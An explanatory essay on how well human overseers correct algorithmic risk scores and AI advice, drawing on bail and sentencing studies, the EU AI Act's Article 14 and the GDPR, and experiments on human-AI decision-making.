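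A simple score also lets a defendant check the arithmetic. Eric Loomis, who pleaded guilty to lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, could not check his COMPAS score because the company behind it kept the formula secret. Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld his six-year prison sentence, partly because he would have received it without the score, and required a written warning on future COMPAS reports. Katsikopoulos and Canellas ask why the trial court needed the score if it made no difference.

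Courts still mostly use simple tools. In their 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning system in use, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

### What changed when judges saw the scores

Virginia began giving judges risk scores for people convicted of nonviolent felonies in the early 2000s, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. If a defendant scored below a cutoff, the sentencing guidelines recommended an alternative such as probation. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

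In an earlier version of the study (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Since the two groups were otherwise very similar, the recommendation probably caused the difference. But fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Across all the defendants covered by the policy, longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores.

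The gap between black and white defendants' sentences did not detectably change statewide, but it widened in the courts that responded most to the scores. Judges appeared to use the scores less over time. The Equal Justice Initiative, a US legal charity, reports that some judges had received no training in the tool and others had no alternative programme to send people to. These judges could ignore a recommendation without disagreeing with the prediction.

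*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings from the first randomised trial of a risk score in a working court, in Dane County, Wisconsin. In about half of the hearings, the judge saw the scores and recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and PSA both chose release without payment | 54.1% | 57.3% |
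| Judge and PSA both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the PSA | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the PSA | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the PSA raised the judge's rate of agreement with it from 70 to 75.5 percent. The share of defendants who had to pay bail stayed at about a quarter, and the judge's error rate did not significantly change. The PSA may still have had a small benefit. If it changed the judge's decision in only 5 or 6 percent of cases, the error rate would have fallen by at most 5 or 6 percentage points even if every change was correct, and a trial of this size could easily miss such an effect.

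Following the PSA in every case would have led to more errors than leaving decisions to the judge, mainly because it recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants, many of whom would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judge. These comparisons treat needless bail and a missed offence as equally bad, so someone who thinks a missed offence is much worse might still prefer the PSA's harsher recommendations. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found no substantial effect on racial differences, but found signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores.

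### When judges overrule the score

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so the researchers could see most of the information the judges had.

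A judge might override the score because she prefers to release more people. To rule out this explanation, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the score at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 percent of defendants, they estimated how many would have offended if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the recommendations but agrees with the score's ranking would do exactly as well as the score.

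Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the risk score would have. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the score, an increase of about 15 percent. Around 69 percent of judges did no better than choosing at random whom to release, although this figure has a wide margin of error. The 10 percent who did better than the score also tended to have smaller racial disparities. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, so a court could not have identified its best judges by counting overrides.

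The difference seems to lie in how judges used facts that the score left out. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of risk, and more likely to release people despite warnings that do predict it. They also reacted to events in other cases. After police arrested an unrelated defendant for a serious violent crime while he was on pretrial release, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, but the stronger judges' rate barely changed.

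Simulations by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2018 had already suggested that judges make many such mistakes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, replacing bail judges with an algorithm could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7 percent or incarceration by up to 41.9 percent. A model trained to imitate the judges also did better than they did. The model would have copied a consistent tendency, such as leniency towards the young, so its advantage suggests that much of what it failed to copy was inconsistency that made the judges' decisions worse.

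### Mercy and other aims

Judges may override risk scores to pursue goals other than preventing misconduct, so showing that overrides increase misconduct does not establish that judges misjudge risk. A researcher who leaves out one of these goals will mistake a judge's pursuit of it for an error. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

At sentencing, judges may legitimately consider factors other than risk, such as how much a defendant deserves to be punished. Stevenson and Doleac's appendix shows how sentences in Virginia varied among people with the same risk score and guideline-recommended sentence.

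| Defendant | Sentence compared with otherwise similar defendants |
|---|---|
| Young | 23% shorter |
| Female | 12% shorter |
| Married | 8% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter |
| Black | 13% longer |

Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, and the score already gave it heavy weight, so the judges' leniency towards young defendants is unlikely to come from ignorance of the risk. It fits a long tradition of treating young people as less to blame. In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that if judges had always followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points for young defendants relative to older ones. It actually rose by 4 points. The judges' discretion may also have allowed racial bias, since Black defendants received longer sentences even after Stevenson and Doleac adjusted for a risk score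 that included race.

Mercy is a weaker explanation for the overrides in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law allowed judges only one aim. Angelova and colleagues repeated their comparison within groups of defendants similar in age, race, education and seriousness of charge. In every group, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the score. A wish to spare young defendants cannot explain why a judge releases the wrong ones. The researchers found similar results when they counted only violent offences or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

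These tests cannot rule out that judges override risk scores out of mercy. Suppose a judge releases one man because he cares for his sick mother and another because he seems sorry. If neither fact is related to risk, her overrides will look random. A finding that many judges do no better than chance could therefore reflect compassion or poor judgement. However, it is hard to describe judges' reaction to a stranger's violent crime as compassion for the next defendant.

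Courts could separate these explanations by asking judges to write down each defendant's probability of offending before they decide. If a judge's estimates are accurate but she releases some high-risk people anyway, she has another aim. If people she rates at 10 percent offend 30 percent of the time, she is misjudging the risk. The court would still need near-random assignment or a similar method to check her estimates for the people she detains.

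### Avoiding blame

A judge may also be protecting herself from blame. If she releases someone who then commits a serious crime, everyone can see her mistake, but nobody, including researchers, can observe whether a person she detained would have behaved if released. A self-interested judge should therefore lean towards detention, even if her risk estimates are perfect.

Albright models a judge who cares only about her reputation. In a simplified form, the judge requires money bail when

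chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost of detaining.

The judge weighs the chance she sees of misconduct if she releases a defendant without bail against the chance that he will be detained because he cannot pay. Suppose she gives the blame for misconduct a weight of 10 and detaining someone a weight of 1, and half of defendants cannot pay. She then requires bail whenever the chance of misconduct is above 5 percent. If an official recommendation to release lets her share the blame and halves its weight to 5, her threshold rises to 10 percent. A defendant with an 8 percent risk now goes free without paying, although her estimate of his risk has not changed.

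Kentucky court officers could already tell judges a defendant's risk level before the state added recommendations in 2011, so the change helps show whether the recommendations themselves affected decisions. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, decisions to release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31 percent. They did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. Some judges had not used the risk levels before, but Albright estimates that the levels had played a part in about 80 percent of cases, so new information cannot explain most of the change. Release without money bail also rose by about 15 points for people facing minor charges who had none of the checklist's risk factors, and whose low risk was obvious without a score.

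Judges may have produced this result by avoiding blame or by deferring to the legislature. Albright (2023), an earlier version of the study, found that the recommendations widened the gap in how often black and white defendants with identical scores received lenient bail. The study concerns bail decisions, so it does not show whether misconduct changed. Katsikopoulos and Canellas cite earlier research by Stevenson on Kentucky, which concluded that the benefit of such tools was unclear.

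Elections provide stronger evidence of self-interest. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but returned to normal soon afterwards. Judges' sense of mercy should not depend on the date of an election. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so there is little sign that judges made better predictions by taking more care while the public was watching.

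Virginia's risk scores for sex offenders reduced sentences on average, which their designers did not expect. Judges could give defendants with high scores longer sentences than the guidelines normally recommended, but low scores did not call for shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency less politically risky for judges. They call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after a convicted murderer who committed further violent crimes while on leave from prison and whose case featured in attack advertisements in the 1988 presidential election. Several judges told them in interviews that releasing the wrong person had worse consequences for a judge than detaining the wrong one.

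This behaviour fits the rational-actor model well, so a bad override is not always evidence of irrationality. Training in statistics would not help a judge who already knows the odds. Clear recommendations might, but they would give more power to whoever sets the cutoff.

### How much weight risk receives

A score can also make risk seem more important than other considerations. In a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people who saw a score predicted defendants' behaviour more accurately than people who did not, though less accurately than the score alone. But better predictions lead to better decisions only if people still balance risk properly against liberty and other aims.

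In a later experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to play either judges deciding whether to release defendants or officials deciding whether to grant government loans. They tested whether seeing a risk score changed how people's decisions depended on the risk they perceived. In the bail task, people who saw a score responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk. In the loan task, they became more cautious and gave out less aid. Both shifts worked against the benefit of more accurate predictions.

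Suppose someone normally detains defendants whose risk is above 40 percent. She thinks a man's risk is 35 percent, and the score is also 35 percent. If seeing the score makes her focus on risk and lowers her threshold to 30 percent, she will detain him even though she has learned nothing new about him. An experiment that recorded only her risk estimate would find no effect.

Judges have more experience than these participants and answer for real decisions, so they may be less easily swayed. The Virginia judges remained lenient towards young defendants, which suggests that they did not let the score replace their other aims. But a judge can also give a factor the wrong weight because she does not know what is in the score. *Risk assessment tools designed against youth offenders*, in San Quentin News, reports research by Stevenson and Christopher Slobogin in which age accounted for roughly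 60 percent of COMPAS's score for violent reoffending. *Breaking open the "black box"*, from the Prison Policy Initiative, cites a survey in which only 29 percent of Virginia judges were "very familiar" with the tool they used.

A judge who regards youth as a reason for leniency may unknowingly give a 19-year-old a longer sentence for being young if she assumes his high score reflects a bad record. If the report showed how many of his points came from his age, she could decide whether to count them against him.

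## The EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, including a requirement for human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates people's credit. The requirement goes further than the approach of American courts, which usually let the judge decide how much a risk score should count.

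### What Article 14 requires

The law distinguishes between the provider, usually the company that develops a system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

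- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on its output too much, which the law calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for the police and border authorities.

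The deployer also has duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and suspend a system that it has reason to think is dangerous.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the responsibility for reducing automation bias as unevenly divided between providers and deployers. The provider has to help overseers stay aware of the bias. But awareness is only part of the problem, and the deployer decides how many cases overseers handle in a day and what happens to those who disagree with the machine too often.

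Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. By one estimate, the radiologists in Agarwal's study gave the AI's predictions too little weight. Warning them about automation bias might have made their judgements worse.

### Dates and guidance

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

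One reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament keeps up to date. A draft standard on human oversight came out in August 2026. The table of contents of the version from Germany's standards body, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), lists one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it.

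The Commission planned to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements during 2026, but does not seem to have published any on Article 14 yet. Spain's AI regulator, AESIA, has written its own.

Regulators will also have to work out how to check compliance. An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button, but *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that ordinary compliance tests cannot easily show whether oversight is effective. The same problem may arise in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa, which already have similar but vaguer rules.

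### When a score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, predates the AI Act and already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly agreed to. Even when a contract or consent allows the decision, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

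A company might get around a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit-scoring company. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, however, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the applicant's score was low.

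The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have no way to get an explanation of the score, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the lender would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The judgment is based on what people do with a score, which is a better test than whether someone signs the form. But this test could also encourage pointless overrides. Suppose a score gives the right recommendation for 80 percent of applicants. If staff overrule a random tenth of the recommendations so that their bank can show they think for themselves, only 74 percent of the decisions will be right.

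Under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox summarises them, human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system counts as high-risk, so a company cannot avoid the AI Act by adding an employee to the process.

### The person the rule assumes

Article 14 works as intended only if the overseer notices the machine's errors, knows that she tends to defer to it, and is willing to decide against its output. In rational-actor terms, she needs accurate beliefs about the machine and herself. She must also care about the people the decision affects, so she is not assumed to be selfish.

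Noticing errors is harder than it sounds, because most of the time there is no error to notice. Suppose a machine gives yes-or-no recommendations and is wrong in a share e of cases. The overseer catches a share c of its errors, but also overrides a share f of its correct recommendations. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she improves the results only when

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

If the machine is wrong in 20 percent of cases and its overseer overrides 4 percent of its correct recommendations, she has to catch more than 16 percent of its errors to do more good than harm. If it is wrong in only 5 percent of cases, she has to catch more than 76 percent. As with the supervisors of driverless cars, an overseer who keeps catching the same share of errors and overriding the same share of correct recommendations will eventually do more harm than good as the machine improves.

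Ben Green made the best-known case against such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of a human check helps governments justify using faulty or controversial algorithms. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all, give evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both for public review.

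Under the draft guidelines, a provider cannot avoid the other high-risk rules by pointing to a human overseer, which partly answers Green's second objection. The first objection is about what people can do, and the Commission's own scientists have tested that claim.

### Professionals overseeing a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, ran a large experiment on whether human overseers prevent discrimination. The experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany. These "applicants" did as many sums as they could in five minutes and played a trust game in which they could return borrowed money.

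The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used each applicant's gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI.

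The professionals with an AI had much of what Article 14 requires. They saw which characteristics it favoured and how it graded each applicant on each one. The researchers also told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants did not follow either AI very often, and they followed the generic one as often as the fair one. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, whichever version they had.

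This weak influence was enough to change who got chosen. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians. A weak influence can have this effect when it always favours the same group. For example, if an employer chooses between a man and a woman 1,000 times, and the man has a 55 percent chance each time, about 550 men and 450 women will get jobs.

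Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Judging by their earnings, the professionals did give the AI's advice too little weight, but the advice also made them discriminate in a way they had not done on their own. A court that asked only whether they "drew strongly" on the AI would probably have found that they did not.

The experiment is a somewhat unfair test of oversight. The professionals' pay depended on how well the applicants performed, not on preventing discrimination. The generic model was also more accurate than the fair one, so the profitable choice and the fair choice could conflict. In lending, the generic model was 92 percent accurate and the fair one 85 percent, although the researchers did not check this on a separate group of applicants. The professionals also had no information about the applicants beyond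 what the AI had, whereas a real recruiter can talk to a candidate.

The first of these limitations may be realistic. The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews described their role as representing their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines, so even a well-informed overseer can put the company's interests before the applicant's. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

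### People and machines combined

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from studies that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people were better than the AI, combining the two tended to beat either alone, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone. A law that adds a person to every high-risk system will therefore tend to make weak systems more accurate and strong ones less accurate.

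Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, think this is too pessimistic, because the people in these studies had little chance to learn. In a typical study, they worked through about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any of their conditions.

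Berger's team re-analysed the results by whether participants got feedback and whether the AI explained its answers. The table shows how the human-AI combination compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations, with the range of plausible values in brackets.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies in which the AI gave explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

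Explanations without feedback were associated with clearly worse results. This may be because an explanation can sound equally convincing whether the AI is right or wrong, and people who never see the right answer cannot learn to tell which. When the AI gave no explanations, there was no evidence that feedback mattered.

The evidence that feedback helps is still weak. Both estimates in the right-hand column are compatible with human and AI together doing no better than the better of the two alone. None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so those that offered it may have differed in other ways. For example, if they used weaker AI, the combination would have looked better even without feedback.

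### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person involved. *Better Together*, an article about human oversight as a means to fairness, also considers accountability and empathy. Some of the other reasons for having an overseer would still hold even if she did not make individual decisions more accurate.

A supervisor can recognise when to stop a failing system without judging individual cases better than the system does. If a lending program that normally refuses 20 percent of applicants starts refusing 60 percent one morning, she can see that something is wrong. But she needs to see the totals, and someone who approves files one at a time may not see them.

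Contestability, the ability to challenge a decision, is also possible without a person reviewing every case beforehand, as long as someone hears appeals and can change the result. That person may even improve accuracy where a routine reviewer could not, because people who appeal often bring new facts, such as proof that a debt on their record belongs to someone else.

Whether oversight provides accountability is more doubtful. It makes sense to hold someone responsible for a decision she controlled. But if she could not realistically have caught the error, her role is mostly to take the blame for the people who built or bought the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, prosecutors charged the safety driver and not the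 company.

Dignity is another reason for human oversight, separate from accuracy. Many people think a person should consider the case of someone facing prison or the loss of benefits, even if a program would reach the same answer. Oversight serves this purpose only if the official really considers the case, rather than clicking "approve" after five seconds.

Protecting dignity by having a person decide can also lead to more wrong decisions. If a program would wrongly refuse 50 of 1,000 deserving applicants and a careful official would wrongly refuse 80, then using the official means 30 more wrongful refusals. Applicants might disagree about whether a human decision is worth that, and an agency could let each of them choose.

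### Making oversight work

Adding a feature meant to help people rely on AI correctly can improve their reliance or make it worse. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and counted seven in which such measures had a positive effect, five in which they had a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. Proposed remedies for weak oversight differ a good deal in how much evidence supports them.

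The best-supported approach is to assign each case entirely to either the human or the machine. The evidence is limited, though, and comes mainly from Agarwal's calculations for X-rays and the Swedish mammography trial, which made other changes besides sorting the images.

Letting the machine handle some cases alone is the remedy that fits least easily with European law. Article 14 probably allows it, since the article requires people to oversee a system but does not say they must approve each decision. The draft standard has separate sections on reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert and monitoring continuously. But under the GDPR, a case the machine handles alone is a solely automated decision and would need one of the exceptions. A bank could reduce the problem by letting the program approve strong applications and sending every likely refusal to an employee, because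 few people will contest a loan they wanted.

**Practice with feedback** comes next because of Berger's re-analysis. It suits radiology, where a biopsy or later scan often shows who was right. It is harder in hiring and lending, where nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done. A bank could find out by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally reject and accepting the losses as the cost of the information.

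Having people make their own judgement before seeing the advice made little difference in the radiology experiments. It is easy to require, though, and recording the first answer lets the deployer see when the advice changed someone's mind and whether the change was for the better.

An overseer needs **time and authority to disagree**. A loan officer with 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which is not enough to call an applicant. But there is little evidence that more freedom alone leads to better decisions. The bail judges in Angelova's study had that freedom, and most did worse than the risk score would have. Extra time is probably most useful when the overseer can use it to find information the system doesn't have.

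**Planted test cases** are mainly a way to measure oversight. Airports do something similar with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. A deployer could mix wrong recommendations into an overseer's normal work and correct the results before they affect anybody. If she catches 20 out of 50, her true detection rate is probably between 28 and 54 percent. As in the hospital test described earlier, the deployer should also count how often she rejects correct recommendations.

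Planted errors could make overseers more alert, or could make them think the machine is worse than it is. Telling them how many errors were planted would help with the second problem. The draft standard's clause on testing for automation bias may lead companies to run such tests. A regulator could then put both rates and the machine's own error rate into the inequality above to see whether the overseer prevents more mistakes than she causes.
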